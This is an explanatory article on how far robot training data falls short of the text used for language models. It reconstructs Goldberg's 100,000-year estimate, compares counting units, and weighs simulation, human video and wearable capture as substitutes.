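# The robot training data gap: how far robot data falls short of the text behind language models

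## What do language models and robots learn from, and how much of it exists?

The robot training data gap is how much less data developers have for training robots than for training large language models. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learned from trillions of words people had written for their own purposes. A robot that has to fold shirts or pack boxes needs robot data, which are records that pair a robot's sensor readings with the motion commands it carried out. Almost none of these records existed until roboticists began making them. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the company Ambi Robotics, put the shortfall at about 100,000 years of data.

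### From recordings to training examples

A language model reads text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. To train the model, a developer shows it the beginning of an existing passage and has it predict the next token. Software compares the prediction with the token the writer used, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to shrink the error. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) points out that one chunk of text yields many examples, because the developer can cut it off at a different place each time. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers, and copying a web page costs next to nothing.

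A robot model can learn in much the same way from a trajectory, which is a recording of one attempt at a task from start to finish. The model receives the camera images and joint positions from one moment in the recording and predicts the next motion. Software then compares the prediction with the motion the robot made while a person was steering it. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the model for a two-armed robot received three small images, one from a top camera and one from each gripper, plus 14 numbers for the state of the joints. It predicted the next 30 sets of joint positions for the robot to reach, covering about one second of movement.

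*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled recordings from 22 types of robot and so needed a coarser format. Its models take in images and a written instruction and output seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The team sorted each number into one of 256 bins, so the models can process a motion as a short string of tokens.

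A sentence stays the same when it is copied from one website to another, but the same seven numbers can produce very different motions on two different robots. O'Neill and colleagues did not align the contributing laboratories' coordinate systems, and some laboratories had recorded positions while others had recorded velocities.

### What one recording costs

A common way to make a trajectory is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records its motions. In *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), a collector first wheeled a robot arm, mounted on a desk, to a new place such as the corner of a kitchen. The collector used a checkerboard to calibrate three cameras, two on tripods and one on the robot's wrist, then typed every task the scene allowed into a laptop, which picked one at random. The collector used the hand controllers of a virtual-reality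 headset to move the arm through the task while the system stored the three camera views, the state of the arm and the commands, at 15 commands per second. The collector then marked the attempt as a success or a failure.

The laptop periodically prompted for a change, such as different lighting or a shifted camera. The robot moved to another scene after at most about 100 trajectories, or about 20 minutes of recorded interaction. Crowd workers later wrote a description of each recording.

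Over 12 months, 50 collectors at 13 institutions used 18 robots to record 76,000 successful trajectories, totaling 350 hours. That averages 17 seconds per trajectory, 19 hours per robot and 7 hours per collector. The total excludes about 16,000 failed attempts and the time spent on moving and calibration.

Collecting an hour of teleoperated data takes a robot and an operator at least an hour, and extra computing power cannot shorten that time. The robot can also be expensive. Allshire and colleagues put the machine used for AgiBot World, a large Chinese dataset, at $30,000. Operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy, and Potter believes only a fraction of what they record ends up useful for training. Fu Jinlong, who leads a group of collectors at a training centre in Beijing, told 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek) that a skilled collector there works eight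 to ten hours a day, and that often only a third to a half of the output is valid (*缺口超过99％，全国都在“火爆”上马*, 2026). Fu can fold a cardboard box in two or three minutes. He spent 14 hours teaching the motion to a robot, and it was another seven months before he saw a robot do it unaided.

### How much text there is

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from about 300 billion tokens, and the biggest models now learn from tens of trillions, according to Potter. In *Will we run out of data* (2024), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text good enough for training, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Epoch AI's page still gave that figure in May 2026.

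This is an "effective" stock rather than a plain count because Epoch AI allowed for developers training on the same text more than once. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the estimate (since updated), forecast that models would be using roughly the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The tens of trillions that models have actually learned from, about a tenth of the stock, seem the fairer number to compare with robot data.

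### How much robot data there is

No equivalent library of robot data exists, only datasets of various sizes, many of them private. Some of the counts below come from people other than the makers. The hours for Open X-Embodiment come from Karl Pertsch, one of its organisers, in Davison's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*. *SLA* (2026) gives the figures for AgiBot World. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives those for π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns images and instructions into robot motions. Two later entries come from *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), which describes another robot model, and Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026).

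GEN-0 and GEN-1 are models from Generalist AI, a start-up that offers them to commercial partners and so has an interest in reporting large numbers. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gave the training data as 270,000 hours of "real-world manipulation trajectories" and compared this with the largest robotics datasets. Five months later, when it released GEN-1, Generalist stated that neither model's pretraining, the long first stage of training on a broad dataset, had included any robot data. The recordings came from people wearing low-cost devices during ordinary activities. This method, wearable capture, records hand motions with gloves, worn grippers or similar devices, with no robot present.

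| Dataset or model | Date | Hours | Trajectories | Kind of data | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | about 2,000 | over 1 million | robot data, 22 robot types | O'Neill and colleagues; hours from Davison |
| DROID | March 2024 | 350 | 76,000 | robot data, 564 scenes | Khazatsky and colleagues |
| π0 | 2024 | about 10,000 | – | robot data | *Vision-Language-Action Models* |
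| AgiBot World | 2025 | 2,970 | 168,000 | robot data | *SLA* |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | – | wearable capture | Generalist |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | over 500,000 | – | wearable capture | Generalist |
| ABC-130K | June 2026 | 3,553 | 134,806 | robot data, 195 tasks | Allshire and colleagues |
| GE-Act 2.0 | September 2026 | 32,000 | – | robot data, possibly some of it simulated | *GE-Act 2.0* |
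| Maniformer | September 2026 | over 1 million | – | collected without robots | Yicai Global |

The rows overlap, so their hours can't simply be added together. For example, DROID is now part of Open X-Embodiment, and GE-Act 2.0 drew partly on open datasets. Still, the number of hours clearly depends most on the kind of data. ABC-130K, which the newsletter Understanding AI describes as the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks, has about 3,500 hours. The largest robot-data row has nine times as many. All three rows above 100,000 hours come from people working without a robot.

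Maniformer, a subsidiary of the robot maker AgiBot, has the largest collection in the table, and it is newer than GEN-1. Some collections of plain video are just as large. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions two of a million hours each. One is the egocentric (first-person) video used to train the model Dyna-2, and the other is HumanNet, which mixes first-person and third-person footage. The paper's own robot data came to 14,600 hours.

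The world's robot data adds up to more than any single row of the table. The data supplier Scale AI told Davison, for an undated article, that it had collected over 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data in one year, using human teleoperators and robots that gather data on their own. In August 2026 Xia Hualin, who runs the data base of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, told China Newsweek that recordings from physical robots amounted to several hundred thousand hours and might reach a million by the end of the year. The magazine itself put China's stock of compliant data from real physical interaction at 500,000 hours. No published inventory supports these industry estimates, and a developer cannot download all of the data.

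### Why the hours do not agree

Sources report different sizes even for the same public dataset. DROID's makers published 350 hours, while *UniWAM* (2026) lists about 365, *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) lists 499, and *SLA* lists 510. Failed attempts probably explain much of the difference. DROID's makers released about 16,000 failures but left them out of the advertised size of 76,000 trajectories, and the 499-hour and 510-hour totals cover 92,917 and about 95,000 trajectories.

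Counting each camera's footage separately can inflate the figure much more. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives two durations for each dataset, one that counts every attempt once and one that adds up the footage from every camera. DROID has 138 hours by the first measure and 414 by the second, because three cameras filmed each attempt. AgiBot World goes from 2,734 hours to 8,036. Counting all three cameras would turn DROID's published 350 hours into 1,050.

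The 138-hour figure is hard to reconcile with DROID's own figures. Averaged over the 92,000 episodes that Zholus and colleagues list, it comes to about five seconds per episode, while DROID's figures imply about 17. Zholus and colleagues say only that they report what they were able to collect and verify, which may be less than the original papers reported.

Counting trajectories instead of hours does not avoid the problem. RH20T, a dataset of tasks that involve sustained contact, reports 110,000 trajectories, but Khazatsky and colleagues counted 13,000, because RH20T counts each camera stream separately. AgiBot World reports over a million trajectories, six times the number in *SLA*.

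Cleaning changes the totals again. ABC-130K has 3,553 hours in its own paper and 3,590.7 on its download page. *SCAP* (2026) kept 1,642 of the 4,126 ABC-130K hours it started with. *ZERITH V2.5* (Han, Ruby and colleagues, 2026) kept 2,363 hours after filtering and recovered another 501 by repairing gaps and misaligned timestamps. Elsewhere in the public data, Han, Ruby and colleagues found corrupted files, cameras out of sync with the robot's actions and, in AgiBot World, a delay of about one second.

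Most of these discrepancies in hours are a factor of two or three. A difference of that size matters little when comparing robot data with a text corpus of tens of trillions of tokens, but it can reverse the ranking of two robot datasets.

### How fast the supply is growing

In November 2025, Generalist reported adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week, nearly three times the whole of ABC-130K. Its dataset later grew from 270,000 hours to over 500,000 in five months, which fits that rate. Data recorded on robots has grown more slowly, as one would expect when every hour requires a robot. The largest training sets in the *Vision-Language-Action Models* survey grew from π0's 10,000 hours in 2024 to about 20,000 for one model and "tens of thousands" for another by November 2026.

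Companies have become inventive about finding people to record. Understanding AI reported that a start-up called Shift offered in May 2026 to clean any New York City apartment for free. The cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps so that Shift could sell the footage to robotics companies.

By the end of June 2026, China had more than 70 robot training centres in operation and another 46 planned or under construction, according to a China Academy of Information and Communications Technology count cited by China Newsweek. At a centre in Hefei, 83 robots from different companies practise in more than 30 replicas of homes, shops and factories. Xia's base in Beijing has 150 robots of 40 designs and a target of a million hours of data; by September it had delivered nearly 30,000 hours to outside clients, Yicai Global reported. Georg Stieler, an industry analyst, estimates that 50 to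 70% of the humanoid robots built in 2026 may go to centres like these to produce training data.

Robot makers told Yicai Global that the quality of the data on sale was inconsistent. Zhang Yufeng, founder of the robot company Unbounded Dynamics, complained that collection facilities lack the atmosphere and complexity of real factories and shops, and several robot makers have started collecting their own data. The centres have tightened their standards in response to demand. Fu's collectors used to be allowed a second or third try at a grasp, but now a slight hesitation or tremor voids the whole recording. The stricter standards should make each hour of data more valuable, but they also mean that the same robots produce fewer usable hours in a working day.

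## How was the 100,000-year figure worked out, and does it survive a change of units?

Goldberg published his estimate in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 and posted a longer version online. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a large vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data, which many people and robots working in parallel had recorded in under a calendar year.

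Both figures are in data-years. A data-year is 8,766 hours of reading or recording, however many people or machines share the work. Goldberg does not name the one-year dataset, but the 10,000 hours of data used to train Physical Intelligence's π0 fit the description, at 1.14 data-years.

His talks give the figure as either a length of time or a ratio. The abstract of *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), a September talk at New York University, gives it as "100,000 years". Two months later, the abstract of *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the "Data Gap"* (2025), a talk at MIT, used "100,000x". The numbers match only because the robot data amounted to about one year. If the largest robot dataset doubles, the ratio halves, but the reading time stays at 100,000 years.

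### Rebuilding the number

Goldberg relies on "commonly-accepted metrics" for turning tokens into time, and credits a post on X from 12 November 2024 by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. His own text gives neither a token count nor a reading speed, but ordinary assumptions come close to his result. According to Arriaga, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning*, the open language model Llama 3 learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. Rounding down to 15 trillion:

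- 15 trillion tokens × 0.75 words per token = 11.25 trillion words
- 11.25 trillion words ÷ 250 words a minute = 45 billion minutes, or 750 million hours
- 750 million hours ÷ 8,766 = about 86,000 years

This reader never sleeps. Someone reading eight hours a day would need about 257,000 years.

Goldberg's longer piece includes images, but in *Robots are not ready to steal our jobs* he derives the 100,000-year figure from text alone. Adding images would increase the total by an amount that depends on how long we assume a person looks at each one.

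Reading speed makes little difference. In a blog post, Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word, which would give 73,000 years for the same 15 trillion tokens. (His own total is 20,000 years, but the 100 million hours he bases it on are only about 11,400.)

The choice of language model affects the figure far more. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would take about 1,700 years to read. A corpus of 30 trillion tokens, within the "tens of trillions" that Potter gives for the biggest models, would take 171,000 years. Epoch AI estimates that there are 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, which would take 1.7 million years. Goldberg's figure of "on the order of" 100,000 years therefore holds for large models since about 2024, but it will become outdated as training sets grow.

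### The robot side has moved faster

Generalist's 500,000 hours for GEN-1 are 57 data-years, which cuts the ratio to about 1,750 if the text total is Goldberg's 100,000 data-years. The ratio is 3,000 if the total is the 30-trillion-token corpus. Both results depend on counting wearable capture as robot data. The 32,000 hours behind GE-Act 2.0, the largest robot-data row in the earlier table, are 3.7 data-years, and the ratio to Goldberg's figure is then about 27,000.

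The one-year figure leaves out data from Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics. In his longer text, he credits the company with 22 years of robot data, gathered over four years as its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. The MIT abstract gives 200,000 hours, or about 23 data-years, in the same paragraph as the "100,000x" gap. Including Ambi's data would lower the ratio to about 4,400.

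Goldberg presumably leaves out Ambi's data because it is too narrow. He argues that general-purpose robots need data with varied tasks, objects and environments, and Ambi's machines sort and stack packages. That seems a fair reason, but it means that identifying "the largest robot dataset" requires judging which recordings are general enough to count. Applying the same standard strictly might also exclude some of the repetitive recordings in other datasets.

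### Rival estimates

Other writers compare tokens with tokens and get very different answers. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) puts Open X-Embodiment at about 1/200,000 of a large language corpus. One way to reach that fraction is to count one token per video frame. At 10 frames a second, the dataset's 2,000 hours contain 72 million frames, and a text corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 208,000 times as large. But models usually turn an image into hundreds of tokens. At 200 tokens per frame, the same recordings hold about 14 billion tokens, or roughly 1/1,000 of the text corpus.

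Sergey Levine, a UC Berkeley professor, estimates a much smaller gap. He co-founded Physical Intelligence, so he benefits commercially if the gap looks bridgeable. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine said his company's data was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used for multimodal training, which combine text with images or other media. He was recalling an earlier count and did not say what unit it used. He chose multimodal datasets because he thought they were a better comparison than internet-scale training data as a whole, so his estimate does not directly contradict Goldberg's.

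Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, converted tokens into robot time. In *A realistic path to robotic foundation models*, he estimates that a trillion tokens would require about 40,000 robot-years, at 50 samples a second and one token per sample. Lambert calls this imprecise, but his assumptions give only 634 robot-years. He may have left out the factor of 50, since one token per second would give about 32,000. At 50 tokens a second, a robot would need 9,500 years to record 15 trillion tokens, about a tenth of Goldberg's figure.

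### How many tokens is a second of robot data worth?

Much of the disagreement comes from how many tokens each writer assigns to a second of robot recording. Goldberg compares a year of recording with a year of reading, which implies about 5.6 tokens a second, the rate at which a person reading 250 words a minute takes in text.

Two recent papers with similar amounts of robot data show how much the rates can differ. The BeingBeyond Team's *Being-H0.5* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model, a vision-language model trained further to output robot motions. The team gathered about 14,000 hours of robot recordings, some of them simulated, then removed duplicates and kept 30% of the frames. It counted 45.7 billion visual tokens in the remaining data. The text in that data came to only 30 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

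*Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VA, a model that predicts the next video frames and then infers which motions would produce them. LingBot-VA was trained on about 16,000 hours of data, only 14% more than Being-H0.5, but the paper reports 1.4 trillion training tokens, about 30 times Being-H0.5's count.

The BeingBeyond Team counted the tokens in a dataset, while Li and colleagues counted the tokens processed during training, which can include the same recordings many times. They do not say how many passes the run made over the data, but their settings imply more than one. LingBot-VA uses 192 visual tokens per frame, so reaching 1.4 trillion tokens in one pass would require about 127 frames for every second of recording, several times what robot cameras normally capture. At 30 frames a second, one pass over all the frames would yield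 about 330 billion tokens, so the run would have needed at least four passes.

Li and colleagues also kept only one frame in four, which raises the estimate to about 17 passes. Dividing the 1.4 trillion tokens by 17 gives roughly 80 billion, reasonably close to Being-H0.5's figure. Qu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Robo Harness*, likewise treat the 1.4 trillion as data consumed and use the 16,000 hours as the size of the dataset. They also cite the robot model OpenVLA, which trained for 27 passes on about 1,650 hours of recordings. Counting every pass would turn those into more than 40,000 hours.

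The table converts the same 14,000-hour dataset into tokens at five rates and compares each result with 15 trillion tokens of text. The rate of 10 tokens a second comes from *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* on It Can Think, in which Chris Paxton counts one useful token per frame at 10 frames a second.

| Tokens per second | What the rate counts | Tokens in 14,000 hours | Text corpus is larger by |
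|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | human reading speed, implied by Goldberg | 280 million | 54,000 times |
| 10 | one useful token per frame, It Can Think | 500 million | 30,000 times |
| 50 | one token per sample, Interconnects | 2.5 billion | 6,000 times |
| 907 | visual tokens in the dataset, *Being-H0.5* | 45.7 billion | 330 times |
| 24,300 | tokens consumed, repeats included, Li and colleagues | 1.2 trillion | 12 times |

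Every row compares the same length of robot recordings with the same size of text corpus. The last row is the least defensible because it counts repeated passes over the robot data but not over the text. Without that row, the gap still varies by a factor of more than 160.

### Nearly identical frames

The main objection to the smaller ratios is that consecutive frames from a robot's camera are almost identical. Levine told Patel that the time steps in robot experience are highly correlated, so the raw data runs to an enormous number of bytes but probably holds little information per byte. Li and colleagues thinned out their video for this reason.

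Motion commands are also repetitive. Zhong and colleagues describe a method, used in the model π0-FAST, that encodes a short stretch of motion as a set of frequencies, much as image compression does. It needs up to 13.2 times fewer tokens than sorting every number into a bin at every time step.

Another reason Levine discounts video is that people writing text have already picked out what matters to them, whereas footage of a street includes the movement of every cloud along with the pedestrians. He thinks robots can partly get around this, because a robot with a task has a reason to attend to some things and ignore the rest.

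Redundancy makes the gap wider than the raw token counts alone would make it. If only one in ten of Being-H0.5's visual tokens carried anything new, the ratio would rise from 330 to 3,300, and if one in a hundred did, to 33,000. To reach 54,000, the ratio in hours, more than 99% of the tokens would have to be redundant. Paxton assumes about that much redundancy, since he counts one useful token for an image that a model would encode as hundreds, but he concedes that he may be wrong to treat the rest as useless. Some tiny differences between frames do matter in manipulation. Goldberg points out that less than a millimetre can separate carrying a glass of water from dropping it.

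Removing similar frames does not change the ratio in hours, however, because deleting nine frames out of ten leaves a recording just as long. A rate of 5.6 tokens a second also already discounts the video by more than 99%. For anyone who accepts Goldberg's ratio, the similarity of neighbouring frames is therefore no reason to think the gap is even worse.

Repetition between recordings does make the gap in hours look too small. A hundred attempts at folding the same towel take a hundred times as long as one, but they don't contain a hundred times the variety. The effect is probably larger for datasets that revisit a few tasks in a few rooms.

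### What each unit can measure

Hours best measure the labour of collecting data, because that labour does not depend on camera resolution or encoding, but they are a poor guide to what a model will learn. Qu and colleagues tested models on picking up 100 different objects in simulation. Faster-WAM, which had trained on under four hours of robot demonstrations, picked up 61, while several models with thousands of hours scored lower. But Faster-WAM started from a model already trained on web video, which is not counted in its robot hours.

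Token counts are useful for estimating how much computation a training run needs or for comparing datasets encoded in the same way, but they can mislead badly when the encodings differ. The training data for *X-Tokenizer* (2026), a system for encoding robot motions, contains about 2.4 million trajectories and 2 billion action frames, each with 26 numbers. Counted at one token per frame, the collection is 7,500 times smaller than a 15-trillion-token corpus, but at one token per number it is only about 290 times smaller.

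A count of trajectories gives the number of attempts, which helps in estimating how many demonstrations a task requires. Arriaga and colleagues compare about a million robot trajectories with Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens, but warn that the two do not correspond one to one. Dividing tokens by trajectories would give a gap of about 16 million, but that ratio has no clear meaning because one trajectory contains many frames.

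Trajectories also vary greatly in length, so converting them to hours is risky. Based on totals quoted by Qu and colleagues, those behind the robot model ABot-M0 average under six seconds, while those in ABC-130K average 95 seconds. Qu and colleagues converted 141,000 AgiBot World episodes to 419 hours, using that dataset's count of about a million trajectories. With the count of 168,000 in *SLA*, the same episodes would come to about 2,500 hours.

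Comparing the datasets by storage size, in bytes, can reverse the result. At about six bytes a word, 15 trillion tokens of English take up roughly 68 terabytes. Uncompressed video from one camera, at 224 by 224 pixels and 30 frames a second, takes up about 230 terabytes over 14,000 hours. By this measure, the robot dataset is already more than three times the size of the text.

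## Can simulation or recordings of people supply the missing data?

Robot data is slow and costly to record, so developers have looked for training data that needs no physical robot. They can simulate the robot, train models on video of people, or have people wear devices that record their hands. These substitutes are usually cheaper than teleoperation, but each leaves out something about the real robot or the objects it handles.

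### Why simulation suits walking better than hammering

In a simulator, a virtual copy of a robot can practise without anyone steering it. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, taught its Figure 02 to walk this way. It used reinforcement learning, in which software scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After millions of attempts, Figure loaded the model onto the physical robot, and the robot could walk. Understanding AI reports that nearly every company making humanoids now teaches walking in simulation. Skild, a start-up that builds robot models, trained one for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

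A walking robot touches the world mainly through its feet, and developers can prepare it for real ground by simulating thousands of different terrains. Handling objects is harder, partly because success is so rare at first. A virtual robot that moves at random may never drive in a nail, even in millions of attempts, so the software has no success to reward. Developers can award points for steps such as touching and lifting the hammer, but they have to design a new scoring system for each task. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, a model with this kind of help needed 50 hours of training to learn hammering, compared with about six hours when it had 25 human demonstrations.

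The other difficulty is simulating physics accurately. The 2017 model learned an awkward grip that probably would not have held a real hammer, partly because the simulator did not model friction perfectly. This is an example of the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a robot trained in simulation runs in the physical world. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, says simulation is particularly weak with flexible objects and rapidly changing contacts. A small error in friction can determine whether a simulated tool slips, and cloth can fold in far more ways than a rigid cup can move.

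### How far simulation alone can go

Ranjay Krishna of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) told Understanding AI that his group had bet on overcoming the gap with "large amounts of diversity in simulation". In *MolmoB0T* (2026), the group used scripted demonstrators instead of trial and error to generate 5,704 hours of simulated data across 94,200 environments. For each episode, software placed objects in a virtual room and varied the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. It then chose a grasp the arm could reach without a collision and carried out the task, trying again if the object slipped.

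One hundred graphics processors produced about 88 hours of data every hour, at $2 to $5 per hour of data. The team estimates that this is only about 2.6 times the rate of human demonstrators working at the same scale, so the savings are more in money than in time.

The resulting model was trained on no real robot data. In 120 trials with a physical arm in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office, it put the right object in the right place 79.2% of the time. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded 39.2% of the time. This is strong evidence that simulated data can be enough for moving rigid objects.

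The team attributes the lead to its data, but the model's design also mattered. A version with the same design as the older π0, trained only on the simulated data, did significantly better than π0, which supports the team's explanation. But it scored only 46.5%, so much of the main model's lead over π0.5 must come from something other than the data. The simulated data also covered only eight kinds of task, including the ones in the test.

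The team's results give less support to Krishna's bet on diversity. When the team trained models only to pick things up, going from 10,000 to 50,000 demonstrations reliably helped. Adding environments while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed had little effect. Adding kinds of object helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot. The team cautions that each environment already had several rooms, so even the smallest set of environments may have been varied enough.

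The researchers did not attempt tasks such as fitting a peg into a hole or handling cloth, rope, food or liquids. On real doors, the robot grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults interfered. Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, is more optimistic, arguing that a model trained on enough simulated environments and robot bodies will learn to adapt to real ones. He has an obvious interest in this being true, and most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed disagreed with him and Krishna.

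### What robots can learn from video of people

Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, roughly a third of his 100,000-year figure for text and images. But he says precise three-dimensional motion is hard to recover from flat images. A robot needs to know how far a hand moved away from the camera and how each finger bent, and ordinary video records neither directly. Video also leaves out force and touch. Jang (2026) concedes this in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* but argues that human video is the only source large enough for general-purpose robots.

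Jang, a researcher at NVIDIA, worked on DreamZero, a model that first learned to predict video from web-scale footage, mostly of people. The team then trained it to predict a robot's actions along with the next frames. It attempted tasks absent from its robot data, including untying shoelaces and ironing. Jang says the robot approaches from the right direction and touches plausible places but does not perform the tasks accurately or reliably. That is about what one would expect if Goldberg's objection is right. The model seems to have learned roughly what to do from internet video, but not the exact motions.

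Most of the better results come from first-person video that people recorded on purpose, with measurements or estimates of their hand positions. These results are therefore weak evidence that YouTube's 35,000 years of video would be useful.

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes a simple way to use such video, which is to treat people as one more type of robot, with 3D hand positions as the actions. The team trained π0.5 on a mixture of human and robot data, then tested it on four situations that appeared only in the human recordings. In one, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human data showed how to sort them by colour. Adding the human data roughly doubled performance across the four situations.

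The benefit of human video depended on how varied the robot data in pretraining was. On egg sorting, the model without human video stopped improving once pretraining included about 60% of the robot dataset, while the model with human video kept improving as the robot data grew. Physical Intelligence also found that models with little or no robot pretraining represented human and robot images very differently, and that these representations became more similar as pretraining became more diverse. This evidence suggests that a developer needs a good deal of robot data before human video becomes useful.

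### EgoScale and the price of footage

NVIDIA researchers Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used much more human data in *EgoScale*, pretraining a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video covering 6,015 tasks. Software estimated the camera's movement and the positions of 21 points on the hand, then converted them into wrist motions and joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. Only 829 hours came with accurate tracking. The rest relied on noisy estimates from ordinary colour video, the kind of recovery Goldberg doubts.

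To measure the effect of scale, the team trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours, then gave each one up to 100 teleoperated demonstrations per task, such as sorting cards or unscrewing bottle caps. The average completion score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The noisy estimates were evidently good enough to help, but the robot did poorly on every task when the team kept only the wrist motion, without the fingers.

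Zheng and colleagues also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of training data:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

L is the squared error in predicting the hand motions in videos kept out of training, and D is the amount of video. Each doubling of D lowers the error by about 0.002. The paper defines D in hours, but the error would then turn negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The team presumably meant thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. Even then, the predicted error reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the improvement must slow down before that.

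In the best-known result, a robot folded a shirt with 88% success after a single robot demonstration. Besides large-scale video, the model had trained on about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings of similar tasks in matching scenes, plus 100 human demonstrations of shirt folding. Models trained without the large-scale video failed, as did models trained without the matched recordings.

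NVIDIA's later GR00T 2 model used over 400,000 hours of first-person human data, and average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Huxiu. That is a real gain, but it took about 20 times as much video as EgoScale used and still leaves the robots well short of finishing the average task. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, calls using human video to prepare robots for arbitrary environments "very unproven" (*Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*, EconoTimes, 2026).

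Human video can also help a robot learn from its own mistakes. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used human video to pretrain models that predict what an action will do and estimate how close a robot is to success. After a failed attempt, these models generate and rank corrections, which become new training data. Success on seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81%. The approach still needs robot data, but the robot collects it without a teleoperator.

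Preparing footage for training can cost several times as much as filming it. According to EconoTimes, an unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 to prepare. At that rate, preparing EgoScale's footage would cost 10 to 15 million yuan. 易 gives a selling price of only 100 to 300 yuan an hour for data collected without robots, so the expert's higher figure probably applies to footage made to one customer's specifications. Ai2's simulated data costs far less than either, at $2 to $5 an hour.

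### Wearable capture and Generalist's scaling law

Wearable capture largely avoids the problem with flat images because a device can record the hand's motion directly. If the device is a handheld gripper, the person also has to pick things up much as a two-fingered robot would. People can feel what they are holding, so they work faster and more fluidly than teleoperators. Generalist gives this as one reason GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0 and π0.

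With GEN-0, Generalist fitted a scaling law of a different shape:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of trajectories in pretraining. L is the error in predicting the next motion on a particular task after post-training, the shorter stage that prepares a model for such tasks. D_c and α are constants fitted to the results, and α sets how quickly more data helps. If α were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the error, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase. Each doubling of the data removes the same percentage of the error in Generalist's formula, so the error never reaches zero. In EgoScale's formula, each doubling removes the same amount.

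Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, because a lower prediction error does not guarantee that a robot will complete its task. More pretraining raised success rates in these comparisons. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from additional data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

Generalist also concluded that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. It compared eight pretraining datasets from several suppliers, some recorded during specific tasks and others while people did whatever they chose. Combining two of one supplier's datasets gave a higher prediction error than using either alone, though the mixture did better on Generalist's other measure. The conclusion is plausible, but the published comparison is weak evidence for it. The best and worst datasets differed by less than 5% in prediction error, and Generalist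 did not publish the datasets' sizes, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of quality from that of volume.

### Is robotics "no longer limited by data"?

Generalist announced GEN-0 with the statement that robotics is "no longer limited by data". Its successor, GEN-1, is the best evidence for it. Generalist reports success rates of 19% on average without pretraining, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1, using about one hour of robot data per task. The averages match the three tasks for which it gives all the figures:

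| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is the clearer evidence for wearable data, because it compares GEN-0 with a version that had no pretraining. GEN-1 used more data than GEN-0, but also more computing power, new algorithms and reinforcement learning, so the further rise from 64% to 99% cannot be credited to data alone. The company chose the tasks and acknowledges that others it tried did not reach 99%.

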